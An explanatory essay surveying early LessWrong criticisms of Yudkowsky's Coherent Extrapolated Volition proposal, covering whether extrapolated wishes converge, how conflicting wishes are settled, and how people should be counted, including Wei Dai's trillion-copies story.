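# Early LessWrong Criticisms of Coherent Extrapolated Volition

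## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and the thread that asked for its critics

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. An AI with this goal would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those improved wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proposal drew objections for years, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI where Yudkowsky did much of his later writing. In November 2010, a LessWrong user asked where to find these objections.

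Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a very powerful AI whose effects are good for humanity, and he divided building one into three problems. The designers must keep the AI's goal stable while the AI rewrites its own code, choose a goal worth pursuing, and find a framework for goals that does not wipe out the human species. He called the third problem the hard part, because an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. CEV addresses only the second problem, the choice of goal. He complained that people argued so much about that choice because it was the easiest thing to argue about.

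Most of the other proposals Yudkowsky had seen were short lists of moral principles for programmers to build in. He thought any such list would leave out nearly everything people care about, and he illustrated this with a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. He wrote a person's values as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is an outcome and each term stands for one human drive. If ten built-in principles somehow give the AI ten terms, V₁ to V₁₀, that roughly match the first ten, the AI and the humans will still disagree wherever V₁ differs from U₁. The bigger problem is that U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ have no weight in the AI's choices, so it might keep everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky granted that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so the sum is only an illustration.

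A longer list would still be the programmers' list, and in Yudkowsky's view programmers are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". They can also be wrong, and an AI that maximises a fixed utility function would stop anyone from correcting their mistakes later. So he looked for a goal that would leave the moral questions to humanity.

### The diamond in one of two boxes

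Yudkowsky introduced volition, meaning what a person would want if they fully understood the matter, with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him, because he wanted box A only as "the box containing the diamond". Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, which he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was.

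Extrapolation means predicting what a person would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts from a complete readout of Fred's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, and adds whatever else it knows, such as where the diamond is. It then produces an estimate of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky described the unknown process in between only as "something complicated" and called it the dynamic. The 2004 paper gives no algorithm for it.

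The diamond case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the real Fred by a single fact. In Yudkowsky's hard case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he cannot yet ask, and different possible future Freds would write different code. But the present Fred's wishes are still relevant. He would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either of those is.

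Yudkowsky called the gap between the real person and the extrapolated one "distance". At short distance, Fred would readily agree with his volition once somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought only short distances were safe between humans, because people predict each other badly and have a strong urge to run other people's lives for their own good. If Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, Yudkowsky thought others should not overrule him. He did not hold a superintelligent AI to the same rule, and much of the later criticism concerns that exemption.

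### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defined CEV in one long sentence, which he described as poetic and then explained phrase by phrase. CEV is our wish if we "knew more", as in the diamond case, and "thought faster", which he stretched to include thinking better. His example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, that person would see, and prefer, a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

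The clause "were more the people we wished we were" matters more. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to do it. Yudkowsky classed this case as medium distance.

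Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" to bring in other people. Predicting what Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell would be inaccurate, and it would miss the social influences that make people kinder. The AI therefore has to predict how people would continue to affect one another. Yudkowsky admitted that this is probably intractable for the real world, but thought it no more intractable than predicting one person.

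Two further clauses limit when the AI may act on its predictions. It acts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so if humanity's course depends on decisions people have not made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. It also acts only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", meaning where different people's wishes agree.

The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets a person's wishes determine which of their desires count, so Fred can have his hatred left out. Yudkowsky used "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" to mean that the procedure can rewrite itself or be replaced by something else. He therefore called CEV an initial dynamic. The programmers write a procedure good enough to work out what procedure humanity would want, and humanity's answer might be a different kind of AI, a constitution,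 or no AI.

### Spread, muddle and coherence

Spread and muddle are two of the three quantities that govern how much the AI should do. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, or how much they vary between possible outcomes. If the best prediction is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is contradiction within a person's extrapolated wishes, as when you would not want a banana if you were given one, but would complain that you had wanted one if you weren't.

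Coherence is agreement among the extrapolated wishes of different people, strong enough for the AI to act on. It increases as more people agree and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opponents reduce it less. Because wishes are weighted, unlike votes in a majority vote, a strong and unmuddled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might, in Yudkowsky's example, cancel a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He said that the variables are matters of degree but gave no units or rule for combining them. He called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc terms that he expected to replace.

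He also deliberately designed the procedure to require less agreement for preventing something than for bringing something specific about, and to let spread, muddle and distance weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now. When spread and muddle together grow too large, the young AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess, so that a failure of the whole scheme would be visible and safe.

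### Why Yudkowsky wanted it

Moral growth was one of Yudkowsky's main reasons. He pointed out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and asked which present customs would horrify people a little further in the future. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A fixed moral code written in 2004 would preserve that year's blind spots. An AI that extrapolates wishes could predict the future revulsion and act on it now.

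He also meant this feature to protect humanity from the programmers' mistakes. He wanted to avoid people spending eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently, and he said no other proposal he had seen accounted for this possibility. Under CEV, if people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, that is itself an extrapolated wish, and the system replaces itself or shuts down. He gave a similar reply to anyone who thought a particular moral theory should simply be law. If the arguments for the theory are so good that any open-minded person must accept them, the extrapolated people will accept them too, though he did not expect any theory to pass this test.

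Another motive was fairness, which would also help keep the peace. If the first group to build such an AI could write its own values into it, every other group would have a reason to fight for control of the project. Yudkowsky wanted an initial dynamic that removed this reason by giving the programmers' wishes no more weight than a stranger's. He anticipated the objection that an imaginary person named Dennis might think it fair for Dennis to own the world. He answered that even a completely selfish person, if unable to substitute their own name for Dennis's, should want the programmers to ignore such claims.

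Yudkowsky called the paper out of date almost at once. It opens with a joke that the contents should stay current until late June 2004, followed by an update saying they had become outdated in two days. He had decided that the paper confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a description of a pleasant world to live in. He thought the rules about how much agreement permits how much action belonged mostly to the pleasant world. If the starting procedure had to compromise at every step, it would also have to compromise on how to stop compromising, and humanity might never get far from the programmers' first attempt. So he now thought that a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite the procedure outright.

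Yudkowsky left the old text in, said it was still roughly right, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. This is awkward for both critics and defenders, because he had partly withdrawn the passages on coherence, which are among the most detailed in the paper, before anyone outside could object to them.

### The thread of November 2010

The LessWrong user Kevin published a short post, "Criticisms of CEV (request for links)", on 16 November 2010. He knew that Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, had criticised CEV, and believed that Dai had offered an alternative, specifying volition rigorously before making an AI. He had searched for the posts or comments without finding them, and thought he might be remembering a comment exchange between Dai and Vladimir Nesov. He asked for links and invited readers to use the thread to criticise CEV and discuss other systems of volition.

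The thread drew 29 comments, few of which supply what Kevin asked for. Dai replied with a link to his January 2010 post, "Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome", which he cited for his suggestion to specify volition "manually". He also pointed to a 2008 comment by Marcello Herreshoff, who doubted that extrapolation would settle on a single answer. One reader searched for two minutes, found nothing, and told Kevin to spell out his abbreviations. Another called CEV technically and politically infeasible, but had never gathered his objections in one place and preferred to wait for something more concrete to attack. Another comment reported that a link labelled as Roko's related ideas led to a copy of Nick Tarleton's paper on CEV under a different title.

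Most of the rest is new argument. It begins with a commenter who found the words "coherent" and "extrapolated" frightening and would have preferred "collective" and "expressed". This commenter also objected that the paper was old and described itself as obsolete. Others replied with the example of the diamond and the boxes. The discussion then moved to whether an AI should work to abolish death if people tell it that this is not a priority, who decides what counts as wiser, and whether open negotiation would better settle conflicts of value.

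The thread is therefore a short request with replies, not a full index of the objections to CEV, even those in circulation by 2010. It contains two useful links and one good debate. In 2012 Diego Caleiro published "Troubles with CEV", a two-part post that gathered many objections from scattered discussions on the web. Katja Grace compiled another list in 2015. The longest of these later collections is a 2024 LessWrong comment that links to about a dozen discussions casting doubt on CEV, with Herreshoff's comment listed first.

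## Would extrapolated wishes settle on one answer?

Herreshoff's comment responded to Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), which argued that the word "right" refers to a huge computation that each person uses all the time but could never print out. The computation includes present values, such as happiness, survival and justice, and the arguments that would change those values if the person heard them. On this view, a person's present values approximate the morality they would hold after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Herreshoff asked why anyone should expect the extrapolation to be coherent at all, even for one person.

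Herreshoff thought that the order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, could influence which arguments they came to trust. An argument that someone already trusts may then change how they hear the next one. This is path dependence, meaning that the final result depends on the order or circumstances of the steps that led to it. Herreshoff warned of "nasty butterfly effects", in which a small early difference grows into a different set of final values. He saw no reason for human values to be immune. He called them "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic", meaning a scatter of drives left over from evolution, not a set of axioms from which every careful reasoner derives the same theorems.

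He ended by asking what the AI should do if there is more than one basin of attraction, or none. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same river. If there are several basins, Fred's final values depend on which one he happens to enter, and if there are none, he never stops changing his mind.

Herreshoff also doubted that anyone could model the idealised person without making moral judgements. Competition between parts of the brain sometimes determines how a person resolves a dilemma. If the outcome depends on whether the person has just had a cup of coffee, observing it doesn't show how a better version of that person should resolve the dilemma, so someone has to make a moral judgement about that.

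Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004, noting that extrapolating a person's wish to be better could reduce or increase spread. Someone torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to become would carry that doubt into hundreds or millions of later decisions. He also allowed that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent final definitions. Both men therefore accepted that reflection could diverge, but they disagreed about how much would be left for the AI to act on.

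### Dai's additions

Wei Dai found Herreshoff's argument convincing. He asked what fraction of all possible computations give the same final answer whatever the order of their inputs. That question supports the argument less than it seems to, because human minds evolved and are not a random sample of possible computations. Dai gave stronger support when he cited evidence that the order of moral arguments affects what real people conclude.

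Dai also imagined a hostile superintelligence that wants to convince you of some morality and then make you stop listening to rival arguments. If it could do this to you with one morality and to someone else with another, human reflection would not lead to one fixed answer. When someone objected that most people wouldn't want to become paperclips, Dai replied that they had not yet heard the argument that would make them want it. He added that all moral arguments so far had come from humans, who aren't very inventive, and yet there was already a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

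Dai also worried that even if reflection does converge, the result may be accidental "and perhaps horrifying from our current perspective", because evolution never prepared human minds to hear every possible moral argument. He asked whether Yudkowsky would let the AI go ahead if the result turned out to be voluntary extinction. Agreement among a person's possible future selves is evidence about how that person's mind responds to arguments, but a further premise is needed to conclude what the AI should do.

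In another LessWrong discussion, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that if a great many moral starting points all lead to a few outcomes, the result may owe more to the procedure than to the initial values. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong writer, replied that such convergence might instead mean that objective morality exists. Convergence alone is consistent with either explanation.

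### A hundred reflections by one person

To compare the replies, suppose an AI runs 100 simulations of a woman named Anna thinking for a very long time about wild animals. Every run starts with the same Anna and the same facts, and only her mood and the order of the arguments vary. In 55 runs she concludes that people should leave wild nature alone, and in the other 45 that they should redesign it so that no animal suffers.

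The majority means little because, with 100 runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so another hundred runs could put the other view ahead. A million runs would measure the proportion precisely, but they wouldn't settle whether the AI should let 55 per cent of Anna's possible selves overrule the other 45 per cent.

Yudkowsky replied that critics had misread the word "coherent". He meant it as a limit on what the AI may act on, not as a claim that anyone's extrapolated volition is coherent. Where extrapolation could settle on several answers, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them. In Anna's case, the AI would neither redesign nature nor make a redesign impossible. If 98 of the 100 Annas would be horrified to lose a species for good, it might prevent extinctions, since the 2004 rules require less agreement to prevent something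 than to bring it about. The real Anna would have to decide the rest herself.

This reply allows for many attractors, which is most of what Herreshoff suggested. It depends on the remaining area of agreement being large enough to be worth building an AI for, and Dai saw no reason to accept that. He wrote that anyone who doesn't expect coherence should do something other than build such an AI, or at least have a plan for when it halts without giving any output. The safe shutdown in Yudkowsky's paper protects people from a bad guess but leaves them without the help the AI was meant to provide.

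Another problem with the reply is that waiting isn't neutral for Anna. While the AI waits, nature stays as it is, which suits the 55 but looks like a continuing disaster to the 45. The AI might also fail to recognize when it should wait. In a 2012 discussion, a defender of CEV suggested that if people's wishes didn't agree, the AI might at worst do nothing. A critic answered that, at worst, a faulty method of extracting wishes would give a powerful AI a goal that made the world worse by everybody's standards. In the example, a bad simulator might show all 100 Annas agreeing on something the real Anna would never accept.

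### Telling people about the order effects

The same defender hypothesized that Herreshoff's objection would no longer hold once people learned that the order in which they hear arguments can affect their values. An extrapolated person is supposed to know the facts, including this one. On this hypothesis, most people don't want their values to depend on which argument they heard first, so they would keep reflecting until they found stable values.

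This point has some merit. If the AI shows each simulated Anna the other 99 and tells her that a bad night's sleep put her among the 45, she has a new reason to distrust her conclusion and may reconsider the argument that impressed her that morning. If a second round of thinking brings 97 of the 100 to the same view, the AI has found the coherence it was looking for.

But the reply concedes that order effects exist, and it assumes that correcting for them leads every version of Anna to the same conclusion. The commenter's argument shows at most that each version's values would become stable. One Anna might settle permanently on leaving nature alone and another on redesigning it, both fully aware of how they reached their views and satisfied with their reasons. Anna also learns about order effects at some point in the sequence, and she must then decide how to respond. She could count the runs,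 look for a compromise, or give more weight to the runs in which she was calm. Herreshoff's question applies to that choice too. Nobody in these discussions had evidence about what the different versions of Anna would choose at this second stage, so the hypothesis might be right, but it doesn't remove the objection.

### Choosing one of the good answers at random

In a later reply, the LessWrong user orthonormal accepted the point about chaos but denied that it mattered much. One procedure of the kind orthonormal had in mind would emulate 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what the AI should do with the universe. The AI would act once a large supermajority supported a plan. Orthonormal agreed that slightly different procedures might steer the AI into different basins, but said that a genuinely random draw from them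 would still give a pretty good outcome. Several outcomes can be acceptable even if others, such as a universe turned into paperclips, are not.

In Anna's case, the AI picks one of the 100 runs at random and acts on it. Whether that is a good idea depends on how bad the worst runs are. Suppose today's Anna gives the present world a score of 50 and both of her possible conclusions 90. Then the draw gives her 90 either way, and waiting for agreement would be a waste. Now suppose she gives the first conclusion 90 and the second −1,000, because the redesign would wipe out everything she loves about nature. The expected score is 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × (−1,000), or about −400, so she would be much better off if the AI did nothing.

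So this reply no longer claims that there is one answer to find, and it assumes that all the likely answers are good. Somebody must judge that before the draw, and in the example it is the unextrapolated Anna. Her judgement may have the moral blind spots that worried Yudkowsky. An Anna from 1800, for example, might have rejected every run that ended in the abolition of slavery. Still, intuitive judgements are more reliable at the extremes, and a filter that removed only plain catastrophes would lose less of the moral growth that Yudkowsky wanted. Of the three replies, this is the most useful to a defender, because it doesn't need reflection to converge. The defender would still have to answer Dai's worry about horrifying end points, which a random draw can't do.

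### Who decides what "wiser" means

All of these replies assume that the AI knows how to make Anna a better thinker. In the November 2010 thread, one defender compared extrapolation to meeting someone who didn't want to abolish death, sending them to LessWrong, teaching them to reason better, and then asking again. The defender said the AI could save time by simulating this, without using any judgement of its own. Another commenter pointed out that someone else would send the same person to church, so the AI would have to work out which of these makes a person wiser.

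The defender admitted the problem and suggested that programmers could write in the 2004 definition, or that the AI could extrapolate what people themselves would mean by wisdom. The first option privileges the programmers' idea of wisdom. The second needs a method of extrapolation before it can start, so someone still has to choose one. A third suggestion was to let the person learn both rationality and the church's teachings, on the theory that nobody who understood both would still recommend church. A devout reader would probably predict the opposite. The suggestion also leaves open which of the two the person should learn first.

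Another participant questioned whether "What would I do if I were wiser?" has a meaning at all. People usually become wiser through experience, and they can't know in advance how more of it will change them. Watching wise people doesn't solve this, because observers see only the effects of a process they haven't been through. The 2012 critic argued that different algorithms for extracting wishes would presumably get different results from the same mind. The critic saw no principled way to choose an algorithm without first deciding which result to prefer, in which case the extrapolation would add nothing.

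*The Meaning of Right* begins a defence. Yudkowsky argued there that people have no neutral standpoint from which to judge their own values and shouldn't want one. They have to use their best current judgement, including their current sense of what counts as an argument. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the pill is not an argument. This rules out brainwashing, and it means Anna can reject some routes to "wisdom" today without proving them wrong from a neutral standpoint. It helps less with Herreshoff's cup of coffee, which isn't offered as a reason and only tips the balance between arguments that Anna already accepts as legitimate.

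One commenter in the 2010 thread first tried to think of ways to make the AI prefer "my/our/rational" extrapolation, then proposed that it keep only the wishes on which all reflectively consistent extrapolations agree. The commenter suspected that this would amount to protecting humanity from existential risk and otherwise leaving it alone. This is fairer than choosing LessWrong over church, and it would produce a much less ambitious AI than the one in the 2004 paper.

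### Progress or drift

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to capture future moral progress, but Slepnev worried that what looks like moral progress may be drift. If values changed by small random steps, those of 1950 would usually be closer to today's than those of 1750, because they would have had less time to diverge. People in any century who judged the past by their own standards would therefore see history as approaching the truth. If this is all that has happened, extrapolating Anna for a million years would only continue the random walk, and there would be no good reason to treat the result as authoritative.

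In August 2008 Yudkowsky gave some reasons to think that not all moral change is drift, because some of it corrects errors. A man who opposes abortion may be wrong about what a fetus can perceive, or an upbringing he no longer endorses may still distort how he weighs his own values. But Yudkowsky also said that a sound plan for AI must be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes had carried it out, since on a scale of a billion years we may not be much wiser than he was. Two years later a commenter asked what "wiser" meant there, if morality is only a computation in human heads. Correcting factual errors explains some moral change, but we can't tell from history alone how much of the rest is drift.

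Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, later suggested a bleaker possibility, that human values may contradict one another irreparably. If so, more thought would not help. Anna might reach the same result in all 100 runs and still hold two convictions that she can neither reconcile nor give up.

### The exchange of 2024

The argument resumed in July 2024, when the comment that collected a dozen critical discussions claimed that nobody had ever convincingly answered Herreshoff. A defender quoted Yudkowsky's reply about acting only where coherence exists. The critic answered that this missed the point because there was no good reason to believe any substantial part of human values is coherent.

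Another defender told the critic to hand over all the money in their bank account, since someone without coherent preferences shouldn't mind. The critic objected that having preferences doesn't make them coherent, and that a clever enough opponent could probably lead the critic through a series of individually attractive trades that ended in a loss. The defender replied that coherence is a matter of degree. People already think some ways of changing their minds are better than others, and CEV means following the better ones, so its output should be at least as coherent as the person is now. The defender didn't expect CEV to produce a tidy utility function, and agreed that values under reflection seem very sensitive to small changes in the starting point.

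After that admission, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The critic agreed that extrapolation would always output some wishes, but expected them to be almost arbitrary and to change again if the AI extended the process, so the coherent part might be tiny or empty. The defender is right that people already have some definite wishes, as the bank account example shows. But a firm wish to keep one's savings is little evidence of whether 100 versions of Anna would agree on the future of wild nature. The critic's claim that the wishes would be almost arbitrary is just as much a guess.

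A third participant expected extrapolation to go in a fairly consistent direction at first and diverge only later, like a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows at the bottom. The AI could therefore extrapolate a moderate amount and stop while the results still made sense. For Anna, it would look at the 100 runs before they separate. Somebody would still have to choose the stopping point, but if the runs agree over a long stretch, a small error in that choice would do little harm. Herreshoff's question then becomes how soon the runs diverge, which researchers could in principle measure.

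## Whose wishes count, and how conflicts are settled

Even if each person reached a single answer on reflection, those answers could differ from person to person. The commenter in the November 2010 thread who disliked the word "coherent" suspected that CEV would handle this by throwing out the wishes its builders found foolish. If humanity didn't want anyone to build a single all-powerful AI, or didn't rank conquering death very high, the builders could call that wish incoherent and ignore it. The commenter admitted that this was a caricature and asked for a better interpretation.

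A defender answered that coherence only measures how far people agree, so if humanity really didn't care about death, that indifference would be a coherent wish. This matches the 2004 definition and answers the complaint about the word. It is a weaker answer to the underlying fear that unwelcome wishes would disappear. The same defender expected the AI to find that people would want to abolish death once they reasoned better, so extrapolation could still remove an unwelcome wish.

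The commenter wanted people to negotiate over the wishes they actually express, perhaps with an AI helping them to understand one another. The commenter thought people with different values could still do this, because those differences give them something to trade. Another participant replied that someone with unusual values would lose either way. If most people want a future you dislike, they have no more reason to give in to you in a negotiation than an AI following CEV has to favour you. When wishes conflict, some must go unmet, and CEV and negotiation are just two ways of deciding which.

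Negotiation and CEV could both disappoint people, but not necessarily the same people. The outcome of a negotiation depends partly on what each side could do if the talks failed, which favors people with armies and disadvantages infants, who have nothing to bargain with. Under CEV, military power is not supposed to matter. But in a negotiation, people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse, and nobody needs a theory of extrapolation before the talks start. The commenter made much the same point, saying that negotiation was familiar and CEV was "a complete mystery".

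### Disputes that knowledge may not resolve

A participant in the thread listed some of the biggest disagreements in history and thought CEV could resolve none of them: slavery, abortion, whether regions may break away, who should pay taxes, how much the state should support people who can't support themselves, how women should dress, and whether women should have jobs. Religious disputes might be an exception, but only where believers follow the rules to reach heaven. Believers who have come to value the rules for their own sake would keep them even after learning there is no heaven.

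Better knowledge would settle some of the listed disputes more easily than others. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved that better knowledge would have corrected. Tax disputes are partly about how taxes affect an economy. Abortion looks harder to settle, since two people can agree on every fact about a fetus and still disagree about what they owe it. The commenter who expected protection from extinction to be the only common ground left may have been too pessimistic, but nothing in the thread shows that there would be much more.

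Yudkowsky has since relied more on strength of feeling than on agreement. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article he edited with others and last updated in 2023, he considers a vegan who fears that CEV would neglect animals. He argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group with a strong objection should be enough to prevent it. This argument depends on the majority caring little, so it doesn't help with abortion, where both sides care a great deal.

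### A trillion copies of one man

Weighing people's wishes requires some way to count the people. Wei Dai criticized this step in a June 2010 short story, "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit". The story is set in 2045, a week before the Singularity Institute will start CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and run it as software. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and he assumes a scanned human counts, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself.

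He has room to store only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. To stop the AI from treating the copies as a single person, he gives each one a slightly different experience before archiving it. The copies don't have to be running when CEV begins.

With eight billion other people alive, Dr. Evil accounts for 1,000 billion of the total of 1,008 billion, or about 99.2 per cent. The 2004 paper lets strong wishes count for more than weak ones, but everyone else's wishes would match his only if they were on average about 125 times as strong.

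Several readers replied that the copies would thwart one another, since each wants to rule the world personally, while the rest of humanity agrees that none of them should. This is a good answer under the 2004 rules, because the AI acts on agreement rather than a head count. It fails if Dr. Evil doesn't mind which copy rules, or if he wants to destroy the world, because the trillion copies then agree. Another reader hoped that extrapolation would make him kinder, but someone else pointed out that a cautious designer has to assume it won't.

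The other defences change who counts:

- **A cut-off date.** The AI could count only people alive in, say, 2000. A commenter asked why that was fair to groups that had grown more slowly between 1900 and 2000, and why Dr. Evil's sudden growth was less legitimate than theirs. Another suggested using the date when CEV was first proposed, before anybody had a motive to cheat.
- **One share for each original person.** A reader who wanted moral philosophers to set the weights expected them to count all the copies together as one person. A cruder suggestion was to count only people conceived without technical help. That would exclude people born through IVF, and another reader called it terrible.
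- **Less weight for similar minds.** All the Dr. Evils together would count for slightly more than one person. But ordinary people who agree with one another would shrink too, as if every political party got one vote however many members it had.
- **Weight by computing time or by hours of unique experience.** Stored copies would then count for almost nothing. The commenter who suggested computing time conceded that it would favour whoever could afford more computers.

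Of these, the cut-off date stops the attack most reliably. It is arbitrary, but nobody could gain by gaming a date fixed before the scheme became public. It would exclude the young, however. With a 2004 cut-off, nobody under 40 would have a share when CEV began in 2045. Dividing one share among a person's copies would avoid that. It would be unfair to copies that had lived separate lives for decades, but they could at least ask the others for more. Neither discounting copies nor dividing shares would stop an easier attack that came up in the discussion, in which Dr. Evil kills everyone who disagrees with him. A cut-off date might stop it if the AI could still model the dead.

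Counting all possible humans instead of actual ones would make both copying and killing pointless. Dai answered that this would require defining "human" precisely enough to pick out every possible human mind. If the designers chose a typical mind and counted every mind close to it, they could get any result they liked by changing which mind they chose. If they used the average of existing people, Dr. Evil could shift the average with his copies.

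The reader who trusted moral philosophers to set the weights wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of a small group of them first. Another reader asked who would choose the philosophers, and jokingly proposed a third, even smaller group. That objection isn't entirely fair, since finding a few people who care about fair weights is much easier than writing down everything humanity values. Another suggestion was to ask everyone what would be fair and ignore those who honestly didn't care. But one of Dr. Evil's copies might sincerely believe that a world ruled by Dr. Evil is fair.

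Dai said the story wasn't about a flaw that a patch could fix. He had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. A defender replied that CEV isn't a moral theory of that kind, though it might produce one. Dai answered that the attack exploits two assumptions they share, that people should get what they want and that each individual should have equal weight. If people can split and merge like computer files, equal weight for each individual no longer has a clear meaning. That conclusion is stronger than the one about Dr. Evil, whom a sensible cutoff date would probably stop.

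### One person or everyone

In a 2012 discussion, a critic feared that CEV would include a wish for many of the critic's friends to die, because many people hate minorities and their hatred may not rest on a mistake. A defender answered that some of this hatred depends on belief in a god who doesn't exist. The critic replied that such believers might want to create their god once they learned that it didn't exist.

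The critic then posed a dilemma. If people's values are ultimately the same, extrapolating one person chosen at random gives the same result as extrapolating everybody, so extrapolating the other eight billion is wasted effort. If their values are irreconcilable, CEV must either do nothing or impose a world that some people find intolerable, and those people would have good reason to oppose building CEV.

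Another participant called this a false dilemma, and as stated, it is. Suppose two neighbours both want clean water, but one also wants an opera house and the other wants a stadium on the same site. Extrapolating either neighbour alone gives clean water and that neighbour's building. Extrapolating both gives clean water and leaves the site as it is. Partial agreement therefore makes it worthwhile to include both people, and neither has to live with the other's building. But each gets less than they would have got alone, and the minorities the critic mentioned may lose more. If they are already persecuted, an AI that does nothing for lack of agreement won't protect them.

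Even someone who cares only about their own values might have a reason to consult other people. One commenter compared human minds to calculators with different faults, and argued that studying many of them may teach you more about correct calculation than studying one. But the commenter also saw a weakness in this argument. If it is sound, an AI that extrapolated only you would discover it and study everyone else anyway. A later commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* drew the same conclusion more cheerfully, predicting that extrapolating from their brain alone would give the same answers as extrapolating from all humans, partly because their brain would probably want everyone included.

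### Why a builder would include everyone

Vladimir Slepnev asked why a group that didn't already want to honour other people's wishes would choose CEV. If the group cares about others, an AI that extrapolates only the group's wishes will act on that concern, and otherwise the group has no reason to include anyone else. Other LessWrong users argued more generally that a team building the AI might accept humanity's CEV as a compromise but would prefer its own. Outsiders then have reason to fear whichever group builds the AI first, since they can't check in advance that its extrapolated wishes include keeping them alive.

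Yudkowsky argues for including everyone partly because it would remove the motive to fight for control. In 2004 he also gave an argument that doesn't depend on the builders already being generous. He imagines an al-Qaeda team clever enough to build a safe AI. These programmers are sure of their religion but afraid of misreading it, so they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he wouldn't listen. They need advice that could correct a builder's deepest errors without assuming what those errors are. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his own volition, and then, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, to include the whole world. By the same reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves.

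Yudkowsky's argument gives builders a reason to include others only if they doubt their own judgement. He set aside builders who are confident, or who don't care whether they are wrong, as people who just want to take over the world, so Slepnev's question still applies to them.

The Arbital article adds that including everyone now alive is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and not Bob's, she has to persuade Carol that her wishes are closer to Carol's than Bob's are, and by then it is simpler to include all three. Yudkowsky uses this to justify leaving out the dead, other mammals and possible aliens. These groups can't withdraw their support from the project, and living people can still choose to protect them. He includes infants and remote tribes, though they have no more power than the dead,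 because ignoring living people seems worse and because their relatives might object.

A commenter on the article didn't find the option so obvious. A rich person might propose weights based on present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter said that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal shares would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to fight, because they would lose most of the influence they have now. I think this is the strongest reply to the argument from peace, because the commenter accepts Yudkowsky's aim and derives different weights from it. The reply doesn't refute the argument from fairness, but that argument persuades only people who already care about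 fairness.

### The 80 per cent and the donors' veto

Yudkowsky himself described an obvious risk of including everyone. If only 20 per cent of humanity turned out to be kind after extrapolation, the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. None of the voters would suffer, since the victims don't exist yet. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in advance, because he thought programmers who adjusted the procedure until they liked the result would have taken over the world. They could switch the AI off and try a different definition, but he would allow only about three attempts.

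Yudkowsky rejected giving more weight to the wise for a similar reason. Samantha Atkins had suggested that a rare group might have the best vision for everyone. He replied that programmers who built in their own test of wisdom would be taking power by proxy. He also argued that if the best people aren't good enough, the AI has to extrapolate them further, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone.

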